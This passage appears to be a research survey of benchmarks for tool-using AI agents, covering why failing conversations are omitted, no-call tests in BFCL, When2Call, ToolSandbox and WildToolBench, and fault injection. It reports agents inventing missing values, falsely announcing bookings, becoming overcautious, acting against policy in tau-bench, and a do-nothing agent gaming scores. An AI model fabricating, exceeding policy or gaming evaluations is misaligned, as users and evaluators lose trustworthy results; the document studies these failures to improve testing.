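ToolTurns also produces many failing conversations. The judge marked roughly 16,000 of the 23,580 conversations as having at least one unresolved request. Testing evaluators on them would require more reliable labels, because the judge's agreement with people was good but far from perfect (a Cohen's kappa of 0.68).

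## Why failing conversations are left out

Shourya and colleagues observe that ToolTalk and MTU-Bench contain only successful cases, but they do not discuss why. The ToolTalk and MTU-Bench papers don't present this as a decision either. They describe, often in detail, how each item was written, run and checked, and these descriptions show where a failing conversation would be excluded. It is mostly an inference, though, that these procedures explain the absence of failures.

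If someone working on API-Bank had written the conversation in which the agent moves the software training instead of the budget meeting and the user replies, "Great, thanks," it would have had to pass through several stages to reach the finished benchmark.

### Writing requests to fit the tools

For API-Bank, Li and colleagues gave annotators a random selection of APIs with their documentation and told them to imagine a query that these APIs could resolve. For the two harder levels, the annotators received one to five APIs and first considered whether these could meet a complex request together. They wrote a dialogue only if they decided that the APIs could.

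For ToolTalk, Farn and Shin gave GPT-4 the documentation for three of their seven groups of tools at a time and asked for realistic scenarios in which a user's task takes at least five tool calls. They sampled from the roughly 400 scenarios it produced, threw out any that seemed implausible or relied on tools that did not exist, and used the rest as a guide for writing the 50 hard conversations by hand. They treated a scenario that relied on a missing tool as a mistake by GPT-4, though it could have become a good no-call case, since users do ask for things their assistant can't do.

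Starting from the tools is practical because the writer knows the right answer and can record it for scoring. For a request such as "Cancel my colleague's meeting", the writer would first have to decide whether the agent should just decline or offer to message the colleague.

This stage mainly excludes no-call cases. The request to move the budget meeting would pass, because the calendar tools can fulfil it. But the writers then had to record the calls that the assistant *should* make, which would not include moving the software training.

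### Making the reference calls run

In API-Bank, the annotator wrote each call, the system ran it, and the annotator based the reply on the result. In their definitions of error types, Li and colleagues note that a call that triggers a software exception "should not be present in the ground truth". Farn and Shin adjusted their databases until the reference calls returned the results they had written down. If a search for a budget meeting had returned nothing, for example, they would have added the meeting to the calendar rather than rewritten the conversation so that the agent says it can't find the meeting.

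The scoring rules also work better with successful calls. Because ToolTalk compares searches by their results, a reference search that found nothing would match any other search that found nothing, including one for the wrong week. API-Bank has a similar weakness, because two rejected calls leave the database unchanged. Neither team gives this as a reason, but failed calls would make poor references unless they were compared differently.

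The conversation about the wrong meeting could pass this stage, because ModifyEvent runs normally when given the software training's number. Someone would have to read the calls to notice the mistake.

### What the quality checks remove

All the developers check their items and discard some of them:

| Items | Who checked them | Share discarded | Grounds |
|---|---|---:|---|
| API-Bank, 400 test dialogues written by people | two further annotators | 21.5% | problems with the annotation |
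| API-Bank, generated training dialogues | ChatGPT | 35% | breach of the design rules |
| MTU-Bench, training dialogues | GPT-4 | about 10% | faulty tool calls or arguments |
| TRACE, 682 generated conversations | people and a language model | 17% | mismatch with the intended case |

For each API-Bank test dialogue, two annotators discussed what to write, and two others checked the format, the logic and whether the calls were reasonable. Li and colleagues put the average cost at $8 per dialogue, or about half an hour of work at the $15 an hour they paid. If the 86 discarded dialogues cost as much as the others, the total comes to about $10 for each of the 314 that were kept.

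Li and colleagues generated the 1,888 training dialogues with ChatGPT for $0.10 each, because the alternative cost $8 each, or about $15,000 in total. When they gave a model all the requirements in one prompt, only 5% of ChatGPT's output and 25% of GPT-4's was usable, so they split the work into five steps, each with its own prompt. In the fifth, ChatGPT checked the dialogues and discarded 35% of them. Annotators later found that 78% of the discarded items broke the rules and the rest were acceptable. Of 100 dialogues that ChatGPT had kept, 94 were usable.

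These percentages mostly represent badly made items that the developers removed, such as a dialogue with a garbled call or a reply that does not follow from the result, rather than conversations in which an agent failed. The 86 dialogues that Li and colleagues threw away are not a collection of failing conversations, because nobody labelled what the assistant did wrong or wrote a believable reaction from the user.

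In a reference conversation, the annotator writes the agent's part, so an annotator's slip looks the same as an agent's mistake. A check meant to catch such slips would therefore also catch a conversation in which the agent deals with the wrong meeting. For MTU-Bench, for example, Wang and colleagues told GPT-4 to look for and correct four common errors in the choice of tool: the assistant claims to have made a call but none appears, makes an unnecessary call, makes a call although information is missing, or picks the wrong tool.

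To train a model to detect such errors, Hamad, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ToolCritic*, had a language model insert one of eight types of mistake into good dialogues. Three of the types are nearly identical to errors on Wang and colleagues' list, which are defects in a reference conversation but are needed in a failing one.

A quality check doesn't have to remove failures. Shourya and colleagues asked their annotators whether each conversation matched a written description of the intended case. If the description was of an agent picking the wrong tool and a user not noticing, a conversation in which the agent picked the right tool was invalid.

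### How often the source dialogues fail

MTU-Bench adds another stage, because it consists of converted dialogues from older collections. Its developers could keep only the failures that were already there.

In most of these collections, people played the user and followed written instructions that led them towards success. In one MultiWOZ instruction sheet, reproduced by Budzianowski and colleagues, the user has to find a four-star hotel in the centre, book it for three people and five nights, and "Make sure you get the reference number". A user who follows these instructions will keep going until the booking works. In *RiSAWOZ* (2020), a later collection of 11,200 dialogues, users had to follow their instructions step by step "until the task is finished". In *Frames* (2017), which contains 1,369 dialogues about booking trips, users gave more than 70% of the conversations the highest rating.

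After collecting the MultiWOZ dialogues, Budzianowski and colleagues asked annotators to report errors, such as users who had not followed the task, and corrected many of them. They also checked that the information in each dialogue matched the original goal, and corrected or deleted dialogues that were suspiciously short or had missing turns. Dialogues in which the user gave up early could easily have been among these.

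*MultiWOZ 2.1* (2019), a corrected version of the MultiWOZ dataset, lists 10,493 places where a user thanks the clerk, about one per dialogue. This is consistent with conversations ending well, but it is weak evidence, because a user who doesn't know that the agent moved the wrong meeting also says thank you.

Searches sometimes fail in MultiWOZ, in some cases by design. Budzianowski and colleagues set certain goals that nothing in the database would match, and gave the user an alternative. The user with the hotel booking, for instance, also wants an Australasian restaurant, but should ask for a British one if there is none. The clerk can say that nothing was found or decline a booking, and the conversation still succeeds.

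In *TRACER* (unrelated to TRACE), Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) give a rough figure for complete failures. To train a detector that predicts early in a dialogue whether it will fail, they first had to label every dialogue. For hotels, restaurants and trains, they counted a MultiWOZ dialogue as successful only if the clerk confirmed at least one booking. For attractions, taxis and the other services, the final state had to satisfy the user's goal.

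The share of failures follows from the detector's results on complete dialogues, where its recall was 50%, its precision 55% and its accuracy 82%. Let p be the share of dialogues that fail. The detector misses half of them, or 0.50p. For every failure it finds, it raises 0.45/0.55 false alarms, which makes 0.41p. Together the misses and false alarms must account for the 18% of verdicts that are wrong:

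0.50p + 0.41p = 0.18, so p ≈ 0.20

About 200 of the 1,000 test dialogues therefore count as failures. The results for partial dialogues lead to the same figure.

This figure is probably too high, because the goals did not always include a booking. A user who only wanted a hotel's phone number, and got it, would count as a failure. The rule can also miss failures, since a user who booked a hotel but not the train they needed would count as a success. Even the real failures would be of limited use for testing evaluators of tool-using agents, because the clerk was a person. People misunderstand requests, but they are less likely than a language model to invent an email address or announce a booking they never attempted.

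For the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset (SGD), the evidence is weaker. Labels on the system's turns show whether a transaction succeeded or failed, and Nourbakhsh and colleagues used the last such label to classify each conversation as a success or a failure. Their detector, trained on MultiWOZ, did no better than chance on SGD, with an F1 score of 0.069. The precision of a detector at chance level is about equal to the failure rate, so this score would fit a failure rate of around 4%, provided the detector flagged at least a third of the failures.

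Hamad and colleagues chose SGD as their source of error-free dialogues because its assistants use their tools correctly. This is consistent with the failure labels, because a transaction can fail even when the assistant does everything right, for example when a restaurant has no free table.

It is hard to tell how many of these unsuccessful searches and bookings MTU-Bench preserved, because its published statistics cover topics, tools and length but not how many calls returned empty results. Some were kept, since the benchmark contains empty results. But in an earlier prompt, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to specify a call only if one was needed and the assistant's reply solved the user's problem. Taken literally, this instruction would remove the call behind a reply such as "Sorry, there is no table at 18:30", along with its empty result.

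*When the Database Fails* (2026) takes the user's opening message from MultiWOZ and SGD test dialogues and adds a failure, which is an empty result, a result from the wrong domain or a service error. This may be because the original dialogues contain too few failures, although wanting 100 dialogues for each condition would be enough to explain it.

*STAR* (2020) is an exception among the older collections, with a separate class of "unhappy" dialogues. In the published example, a user asks for a room at the Hilton, changes to the Old Town Inn and then decides on the Shadyside Inn. The clerk's job is harder than in a "happy" dialogue, but an unhappy dialogue does not necessarily fail.

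### Conversations as training data

Some benchmarks are produced by the same process as a training set. Wang and colleagues drew 54,367 training dialogues and 431 test dialogues from one set of converted dialogues. ToolLLM kept only the solution paths that passed and trained ToolLLaMA on them.

In imitation training, a model learns to reproduce the assistant's part of each conversation. If the assistant in a training example moves the wrong meeting and reports success, the model learns to do that too. Li and colleagues saw how closely a model can stick to its examples when Lynx, which they trained on API-Bank's generated dialogues, sometimes called APIs from its training that were not available in the test. Anyone who builds a dataset for imitation therefore has a strong reason to keep mistakes out.

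This explanation fits MTU-Bench and ToolLLM better than it fits the other benchmarks. People wrote API-Bank's test dialogues separately from the generated training dialogues, and ToolTalk has no training set, so both could have included failures without harming a model.

Simple imitation requires clean examples, but failing conversations can also be useful in training if they carry a label. *Learning from Relevant Subgoals in Successful Dialogs using Iterative Training* (2024) describes a method in which a dialogue system produces five new dialogues for each of 4,218 MultiWOZ goals in every round. A program sorts the dialogues into successful and unsuccessful. The method then compares the two groups for the same goal, so it cannot use a goal for which all five dialogues succeed.

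### The difficulty of labelling failure

A successful conversation about the budget meeting ends with that meeting on Thursday at 3 pm. A failing one could end with the wrong meeting on Thursday, the right one on Friday, or no change and a false confirmation. A developer who wants to include failures has to choose which of these to cover, then write or generate examples of each.

Hamad and colleagues wrote five to seven examples by hand for each of their eight error types before a language model could produce the other 2,400. They then inspected ten generated dialogues of each type and changed the prompt if more than one was wrong. Shourya and colleagues could generate good conversations from a description alone, but for the failing ones they also had to prepare an example of each case by hand. These extra steps suggest that failing conversations cost more to make, but how much more is unknown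 because neither team reports a price per conversation to compare with API-Bank's $8.

Recording failures as they happen is also expensive. Hamad and colleagues consider live conversations between agents and people the ideal test, but call them impractical because of their cost and complexity.

Developers must also decide what counts as a failure. In *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016), an agent sells cinema tickets to a simulated user. The dialogue succeeds if the agent answers all the user's questions and books the right tickets within a limited number of turns. Sometimes no ticket in the database matches what the user wants, and the agent correctly says so. The developers concede that this could be called a success, but they count it as a failure because the user has no ticket.

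Suppose a user wants a table at an Australasian restaurant. The agent searches correctly, finds none and says so, and the user ends the conversation. Under four rules for judging dialogues, the verdicts would be:

| Rule | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* | failure | the agent booked nothing |
| Nourbakhsh and colleagues, for MultiWOZ | failure | the conversation contains no confirmed booking |
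| Nourbakhsh and colleagues, for SGD | success | the agent never attempted a transaction |
| Farn and Shin, for ToolTalk | success | the search matches the reference |

The second and third rules come from the same paper. Nourbakhsh and colleagues had to work with the labels each dataset provided, and they treat SGD dialogues without a transaction as successful by default. For a third dataset, ABCD, made up of customer service conversations, they count a dialogue as successful if the agent completes at least 80% of the required steps in order. If an agent verifies a customer's identity, finds the order, checks the policy and explains the refund, but never issues it, the dialogue would still count as successful because the agent completed four of the five steps.

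Some cases remain unclear even with a detailed definition. Shourya and colleagues found two of their failure types ambiguous "even for humans", both involving incorrect input to a tool. If the user gives the wrong date and the agent passes it on, the call is wrong, but it is debatable whether the agent made a mistake. Developers who include only successful conversations avoid most of these arguments. This plausibly made successful conversations more attractive to them, although none of them mentions it.

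### Access to real conversations

The most convincing failing conversations would come from assistants that people use. Budzianowski and colleagues described the main obstacle in 2018, five years before the first of the tool-use benchmarks. Researchers need a working system before they can record people talking to it. The system's weaknesses then affect the recordings, because users learn to phrase requests simply enough for it to understand.

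Developers of the first tool-use benchmarks must have faced the same problem. OpenAI introduced function calling in June 2023, the year API-Bank, ToolTalk and ToolLLM appeared. There can't have been many records then of ordinary people using such assistants, successfully or not.

Companies have since collected plenty of them, but a conversation about someone's calendar or email contains private information about the user and often about other people too. This is a good reason not to publish it, and probably an important one, but direct evidence is hard to find. Li and colleagues come closest when they say that they can't report results for a commercial tool-using model at their company "due to anonymity reasons". They probably mean that naming the product would have revealed their identity to the reviewers, so the remark is weak evidence about users' privacy.

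Privacy doesn't rule out research on real failures. Let's Go, a telephone service with live bus timetables, supplied the recordings for the first Dialog State Tracking Challenge, a public competition for dialogue researchers. USS includes 3,300 real chats from an online shop, although they contain no tool calls. SPUR and UXBench use real conversations from AI assistants.

### Why agent benchmarks can do without them

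Agent benchmarks generally don't need failing conversations because the agents being tested produce failures themselves, as Farn and Shin found with GPT-4. A failing reference conversation would also penalize correct agents. For example, if the reference showed the software training being moved by mistake instead of the budget meeting, an agent that moved the budget meeting would lose marks.

These benchmarks need hard tasks, which also stay useful for longer than records of old models' mistakes. A collection of GPT-3.5's failures from 2023 would mainly document the weaknesses of a model that few people still use. Researchers can give the same hard tasks to a new agent to see where it fails, and write harder ones when the tasks become too easy.

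The best argument for including failing conversations is that they could test whether an agent can recover from mistakes. For example, a task could start with a history in which the wrong meeting has been moved and the user has just written, "No, the other one." The agent would then have to move both meetings to the right times. The developer would still have to specify that outcome, since the failing conversation is only the starting point. ToolTalk can't test recovery, because it restores the correct history before every turn. ToolTurns takes another approach, using a simulated user and letting agents continue from their own mistakes.

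This defence does not apply to evaluator benchmarks, or to the lack of cases where the assistant should call no tool or where a tool fails. Annotators who may only imagine queries that the APIs can resolve will never write one that the assistant should say it can't fulfil.

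## Tests where the right answer is to ask, decline or do nothing

Several newer benchmarks do contain requests that an agent should not simply carry out. Their developers usually start from a task that works and change one thing, so that the correct call is no longer possible or no longer allowed. With the request "Move my budget meeting to Thursday at 3 pm", there are three ways to do this:

| What the developer changes | Calendar example | What the agent should do |
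|---|---|---|
| Removes the needed tool | The agent has QueryCalendar but not ModifyEvent | Say that it can't move the meeting |
| Removes a required argument | The user writes only "Move my budget meeting" | Ask for the new time |
| Adds a rule against the action | Only the organiser may move a meeting, and the user is not the organiser | Decline and explain why |

Such tasks are easier to write than to score. The simplest rule is to pass the agent if it makes no tool call, but an agent that has crashed would also pass.

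### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes its benchmark as the de facto standard for testing function calls. The current version, BFCL v4, has 5,106 tasks, according to *BFCL-v4*, a documentation page for EvalScope, a program that runs the benchmark. In 1,124 of them, the "irrelevance" tasks, none of the functions fits the request. In one, the user asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5 metres, but the only function calculates body mass index from weight and height. The agent passes if it makes no call, and fails if it calls the function with a weight of 10 and a height of 5.

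The best reply here is probably "25 square metres", since the calculation needs no tool. But *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) points out that BFCL checks only whether the model makes a call. "I can't help with that" therefore passes, and an empty reply presumably does too.

BFCL also has 200 multi-turn tasks, each in four variants. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) lists these as base, missing function, missing parameter and long context. The missing-parameter variants are about 7% longer than the base versions, probably because the user supplies the missing detail in a later message. If so, an agent can't pass by never making the call, because the call is required once the user gives the detail. These variants are a better test than the irrelevance tasks, since each has a base version in which the same call is right from the start.

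According to EvalScope, web search and memory tasks make up 40% of the overall score, tasks with several messages 30%, two groups of ordinary calls 10% each, and irrelevance tasks, listed as "hallucination", the remaining 10%. Half of the tasks with several messages are missing-function and missing-parameter variants, so these variants account for 15% of the overall score.

On BFCL, an agent that never called a function would get a perfect irrelevance score but little more than 10 points out of 100 overall. A high irrelevance score is therefore informative only alongside the scores for ordinary calls. BFCL also has 16 tasks that test the opposite case, where one of the functions is relevant, but they don't count towards the final score.

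### When2Call

Ross and colleagues designed When2Call to test what a model does when it should not call a tool. They took questions written by people from an earlier version of BFCL and used a language model, Mixtral 8x22B, to filter out those that a knowledgeable model could answer alone, such as the area of a triangle. Mixtral then helped to turn each remaining question into up to three:

- the original question, where the right answer is the original tool call
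- the same question without one required detail, where the right answer is a follow-up question
- a related question that the tool can't answer, where the right answer is to say so

The mismatches between question and tool are subtler than in BFCL. For example, the user asks for students' grades, but the model has access to a database of student records that doesn't include grades.

The test set has 3,652 questions. The right answer is a tool call for 1,295 of them, a follow-up question for 1,062 and an admission that the model can't answer for 1,295. Each question comes with a prepared answer of each type, plus a direct answer, which is always wrong because the model can't get the facts without a tool. Ross and colleagues calculate the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers and count the most probable one as its choice.

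They could not do this with closed models, so they let three OpenAI models answer 300 of the questions freely, and GPT-4 Turbo sorted the replies into the four types. These are the results for six models, all from 2024 or earlier, with their scores on the earlier version of BFCL:

| Model | When2Call, right type of answer | When2Call, tool call despite having no tools | BFCL, irrelevance | BFCL, correct calls |
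|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3% | 22% | 35.6% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4o | 61.3% | 26% | 83.8% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 54.2% | 41% | 80.7% | 76.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 49.2% | 23% | 61.1% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.1% | 57% | 36.5% | 68.3% |
| xLAM 7B | 42.7% | 24% | 79.8% | 58.3% |

For comparison, a model that always called a tool would score about 35% in the first column. The OpenAI figures in the second column are rough, because only 18 of the 300 questions come without any tools.

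A model's irrelevance score on BFCL is a poor predictor of how it will do on When2Call. GPT-4 Turbo made a call in almost two-thirds of the irrelevance tasks but was the best of the six models on When2Call. The small model xLAM 7B usually avoided irrelevant calls, but Ross and colleagues found that the xLAM and Qwen models rarely admitted that they could not answer. Instead, they asked for more information or made up an answer, and BFCL would give full marks for either.

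When2Call uses GPT-4 Turbo only to sort replies by type, so a model that asks for a detail the user has already given would still get credit for a follow-up question. Ross and colleagues checked a sample by hand and estimate that 8% of the questions and 6% of the answers are faulty, so even an ideal model would not score 100%.

### Why models guess instead of asking

Models also guess when the requests come from real users. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews studies of how agents fail, including NoisyToolBench, a 2024 benchmark of unclear instructions. When a request lacked a required detail, the models tended to invent a plausible value. That study's explanation is that language models learn by predicting the next word, and a tool call with an empty argument looks like text that needs completing.

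Ross and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, that public training data for tool use contains many examples of calls but few of models declining or asking. They tested this by training two small models, first on existing tool-use data alone and then with examples from When2Call added. In one version the models imitated the right answers, and in the other they learned from pairs of right and wrong answers, using a method called reward-aware preference optimization (RPO).

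| Model and training | When2Call | BFCL, irrelevance | BFCL, correct calls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4B, existing data only | 47.8% | 41.1% | 57.9% |
| 4B, with imitation | 67.8% | 67.5% | 51.7% |
| 4B, with RPO | 69.1% | 77.4% | 54.0% |
| 8B, existing data only | 49.1% | 36.3% | 62.2% |
| 8B, with imitation | 68.2% | 61.0% | 57.5% |
| 8B, with RPO | 70.0% | 78.1% | 62.5% |

The large gains suggest that models guess mostly because of what they saw in training, not because predicting the next word makes guessing unavoidable. Models may have improved on When2Call partly by learning how its answers are worded, but that can't explain their better irrelevance scores on BFCL.

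Imitation also made both models worse at ordinary calls, because they became too cautious. The first two columns don't show this decline. With RPO, the larger model kept its accuracy on ordinary calls and the smaller one lost about four points.

### ToolSandbox

BFCL's irrelevance tasks and When2Call test a single response. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) tests whole conversations, in which GPT-4o plays the user and the agent can change settings and databases. Two experts wrote its 1,032 scenarios, which use 34 tools for tasks such as messaging, setting reminders, and looking up maps and weather.

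There are many ways to complete such a conversation, so Lu and colleagues do not compare it with a fixed list of calls. They define milestones, which are events that must happen, and minefields, which are events that must not. In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. The milestones are:

1. The settings show that cellular service is on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the right arguments, before or after the first milestone.
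3. The agent calls the function for sending messages with the right arguments, after the first two.
4. The database contains a message to the right number with roughly the right text.

A program compares every turn with every milestone, rates the similarity from 0 to 1, and looks for the assignment of turns to milestones that gives the highest average while respecting the required order. It does the same for the minefields. The final score is:

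score = milestone score if the minefield score is 0, otherwise 0

In the insufficient-information scenarios, Lu and colleagues withhold a tool that the agent needs. One request requires the current time, but the agent has no tool that returns it. The agent does have timestamp_diff, which calculates the difference between two times. The agent could only call this function with an invented time, so the test treats the call as a minefield. GPT-4 made up the current time, called the function, and scored 0.

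Naming the forbidden event has an advantage over BFCL's ban on all calls, because the agent can still look things up without losing marks.

The milestone score gives partial credit, so converting it to pass or fail can be misleading. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* follows earlier work in counting any score above 0.55 as a success. An agent that completely missed one of four milestones could still pass with a score of 0.75.

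The simulated user can also cause errors by supplying a detail that the user is not supposed to know. Lu and colleagues therefore told GPT-4o, their simulated user, what the user knows and gave it sample dialogues. This reduced the share of conversations with invented information from 12.4% to 7.0%. It also reduced cases where the simulated user ignored its instructions from 6.2% to 0.8%.

The results show what can go wrong when a test rewards an agent for not calling:

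| Model | All scenarios | Several tool calls | Insufficient information |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 80.1 | 42.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.2 | 70.0 | 57.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.6 | 73.9 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.4 | 49.8 | 76.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.8 | 9.5 | 76.8 |
| Gorilla OpenFunctions v2 | 25.6 | 8.2 | 69.2 |

Mistral 7B had the best insufficient-information score of all 13 models, though it could hardly use tools. It often mistook a request for a programming exercise and wrote code instead of calling a tool, so it rarely touched a minefield. Lu and colleagues call such scores a side effect, not a positive outcome. They still conclude that the category is valuable for evaluating reasoning, because strong models do badly in it. Their argument is convincing for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was good at calling tools but often invented the information it lacked. But an agent can score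 well either because it understands the problem or because it can't use the tools.

### Incomplete requests in longer conversations

Wang and colleagues' HammerBench, the benchmark for assistants on mobile phones, includes "imperfect" requests, which lack necessary details, and scores the agent at individual points in the conversation. Besides an overall success rate, the benchmark measures how often the agent picks the right function, how often it leaves out an argument, and how often it invents an argument's name. The last measure probably does not detect the more common mistake of putting an invented value under the right name, such as a made-up time under new_start.

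*Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an ICLR paper, mixes ordinary requests with cases where the model should not call a tool. Its benchmark, WildToolBench, has 256 dialogues with four tasks each. The scenarios and typical user behaviour come from real logs. Language models wrote the dialogues, and people selected and rewrote the messages. For example, a synthetic user who had asked about the weather in Beijing would repeat the whole question for Shanghai, and an editor changed this to "How about Shanghai?"

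A quarter of the tasks need one tool call, a quarter need several, a quarter require the agent to ask for details first, and a quarter need no tool. Yu and colleagues tested 57 models. The newest are from 2025, so current models may do considerably better:

| Model | One call | Several calls | Ask first | No tool needed | All four tasks right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 56.6% | 40.2% | 52.3% | 94.9% | 14.5% |
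| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1% | 36.3% | 46.9% | 86.7% | 14.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.2% | 43.8% | 41.8% | 80.5% | 12.5% |
| Grok-4 | 59.4% | 41.4% | 33.6% | 66.0% | 10.2% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 55.9% | 39.8% | 41.8% | 82.4% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | 46.1% | 34.4% | 31.6% | 84.4% | 5.9% |
| Hammer2.1-1.5B | 4.7% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 96.1% | 0.0% |

Yu and colleagues emphasise that no model got all four tasks right in more than 15% of the dialogues. This is less bad than it sounds, because a model can do much better on each task and still rarely get all four right. Gemini 2.0 Thinking was right on 78%, 64%, 52% and 50% of the first, second, third and fourth tasks. If its mistakes were independent, it would get all four right in 13% of dialogues (0.78 × 0.64 × 0.52 × 0.50), close to the 14.5% it achieved.

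The columns for the two kinds of no-call case are more informative. Hammer2.1-1.5B, a very small model, scored highest of all 57 models on tasks that need no tool, because it almost never makes a successful call. Yet it failed nearly all the tasks in which it should have asked the user a question. If not making a call were enough to pass those tasks, the model should have done well on them too. The scoring probably also requires the right call after the user answers. The dialogues average 5.27 user turns for four tasks, which fits this explanation because it leaves room for about one answer per dialogue.

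The best model passed only about half of the tasks that require asking a question. According to Yu and colleagues, the usual mistake was to call a tool straight away.

They also broke down each model's errors by percentage, converted here to counts. Gemini 2.0 Thinking made 399 errors, including 98 refusals and 32 in the category "wrong name / missing info". Grok-4 made 511, including 19 refusals and 123 in that category. Grok-4 was much more likely to act, but it scored only slightly better on tasks that need calls and did far worse on the no-call cases.

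### τ-bench and the agent that does nothing

τ-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues released in 2024, tests customer service agents for an airline and an online shop. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow the company's policy. At the end, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. This is a good way to score an ordinary task, since the agent can reach the right state by any route and search as much as it likes.

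The method has a weakness when the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the state unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also reaches the right final state.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty replies. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent that used GPT-4o, but only 6% of the shop's tasks. It passed the airline tasks without reading the ticket rules, looking up the booking or telling the customer anything. Zhu and colleagues regard this as a failure of "task validity", the principle that an agent should be able to pass a task only if it has the skill the task is supposed to test.

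The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* project later ran 14 models on 50 of the airline tasks. If these are the tasks from the audit, the silent agent's 38% amounts to 19 of them:

| Agent | Score | Tasks passed, of 50 | Minimum failures among the 19 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 27 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44% | 22 | 0 |
| Agent that does nothing | 38% | 19 | 0 |
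| GPT-5, medium effort | 30% | 15 | 4 |
| o3, medium effort | 20% | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16% | 8 | 11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10% | 5 | 14 |

The last column follows from the scores. An agent that passed 15 tasks in total must have failed at least four of the 19 that can be passed by doing nothing. Unless the run crashed, an agent can fail these tasks only by changing the database when it should not have. The silent agent's score therefore shows that the benchmark gives credit for doing nothing, and that several well-known models did things for customers that they should have refused to do.

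These tasks have a large effect on the better agents' scores. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 27 of the 50 tasks, but its success rate on the 31 that require a change could be anywhere from 26% (8 tasks), if it passed all of the other 19, to 87% (27 tasks), if it passed none of them.

The successor, τ²-bench (2025), adds telecom tasks in which the customer can also act, for instance by changing a setting on their phone. In the comparison scores Yu and colleagues collected, GPT-5 solved 96.7% of these tasks and GPT-4o 25.1%. The loophole makes little difference to a score as high as GPT-5's. Even if 38% of the telecom tasks required no change, GPT-5 would have solved about 95% of the rest.

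The audit's checklist has had some influence on later benchmarks. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark for investment banking, goes through the checklist and reports that an agent that does nothing would score 0 because it would not deliver any files. That is enough for tasks that always end in a document, but a test of refusals needs another way to ensure that an agent that does nothing scores 0.

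### Pairing the tasks and checking the reply

A benchmark can rule out both the silent agent and the overeager one if it pairs each no-call case with a nearly identical task in which the call is right, and also checks the agent's reply. Suppose that one user writes "Move my budget meeting" and another writes "Move my budget meeting to Thursday at 3 pm". Five agents would get these results:

| Agent | Incomplete request, checking only for changes | Incomplete request, also checking the reply | Complete request |
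|---|---|---|---|
| Never does or says anything | pass | fail | fail |
| Says it has moved the meeting, but makes no call | pass | fail | fail |
| Always asks for the time | pass | pass | fail |
| Always moves the meeting, inventing a time if necessary | fail | fail | pass |
| Asks only if the time is missing | pass | pass | pass |

Only the last agent passes both tasks. The third agent always asks for the time, so it would score 50% if each task counted separately. The scoring should therefore require an agent to pass both tasks in a pair, which gives the third agent 0%. The check on the reply is just as necessary, because without it the first two agents look as careful as the last one on the incomplete request.

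The two requests in a pair should differ only in the detail that determines the right response. If the no-call request is about triangles and the other is about meetings, an agent can pass both by noticing the topic. BFCL's variants and When2Call come closest to this design, since both derive the no-call cases from tasks that an agent can complete. But their main scores are averages over tasks, not pairs. For refusals on policy grounds, the case with the non-refundable ticket would be paired with one where the customer is allowed to change the ticket.

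Checking the reply is harder than checking the database. A program can search the reply for a phrase, but Zhu and colleagues warn that such searches can overlook a negation. A search for "non-refundable" will also accept "Your ticket isn't non-refundable." An agent can also pass the search by listing every possible answer. A language model can judge whether the agent asked for the missing time or gave the correct reason for refusing, provided that the developers have compared its judgments with people's.

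Developers can easily run an agent that does nothing and another that always makes a call. If either gets a substantial score on the no-call cases or their partners, the developers should publish that score next to the real agents' scores, so readers can see how much of a result requires any skill.

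## Tests where the tool returns an error or a wrong result

Developers use fault injection to test how an agent copes with a broken tool. A program between the agent and the tool leaves the request unchanged but replaces the real response with a faulty one at a chosen step. Because the developers know what went wrong and when, they can check whether the agent noticed.

### Types of fault and the right response

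Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, sort faults by two properties: whether the response contains an error, and whether the fault disappears when the agent tries again. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has a list of prepared error messages for each kind. Applied to the request to move the budget meeting to Thursday, the common faults look like this:

| Fault | What the calendar returns | What a good agent does |
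|---|---|---|
| Temporary error | "Service Temporarily Unavailable" | Tries again |
| Permanent error | "Tool Permanently Removed" | Uses another tool that does the same job, or tells the user that it can't move the meeting |
| Renamed argument | An error saying that event_id is unknown | Finds the new name and corrects the call |
| Empty result | A success status and no data | Says that the search returned nothing, without concluding that there is no meeting |
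| Unreadable value | A start time of "#Zx!!" | Says that it can't read the time |
| Impossible value | A meeting that ends before it starts | Searches again, then reports the contradiction |
| Outdated value | Last week's calendar, with its date | Warns the user that the information may be out of date |
| Plausible false value | Friday instead of Wednesday | Nothing unusual, because this response gives no sign of a fault |

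If SendMessage times out, the message may already have been sent, so the agent should check before trying again. The right response also depends on the error message. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) treats an ordinary rate limit as a recoverable error but a suspended account as a permanent one. *AgentCheck* (2026) adds that an agent without permission should report this and not look for a way around it.

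Developers can also alter the tool descriptions before the agent makes any call. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) replaces a tool's name with something like an internal code, or makes its description vaguer. The agent should then choose a tool based on what the description still reveals about its function.

### Faults that the response does not reveal

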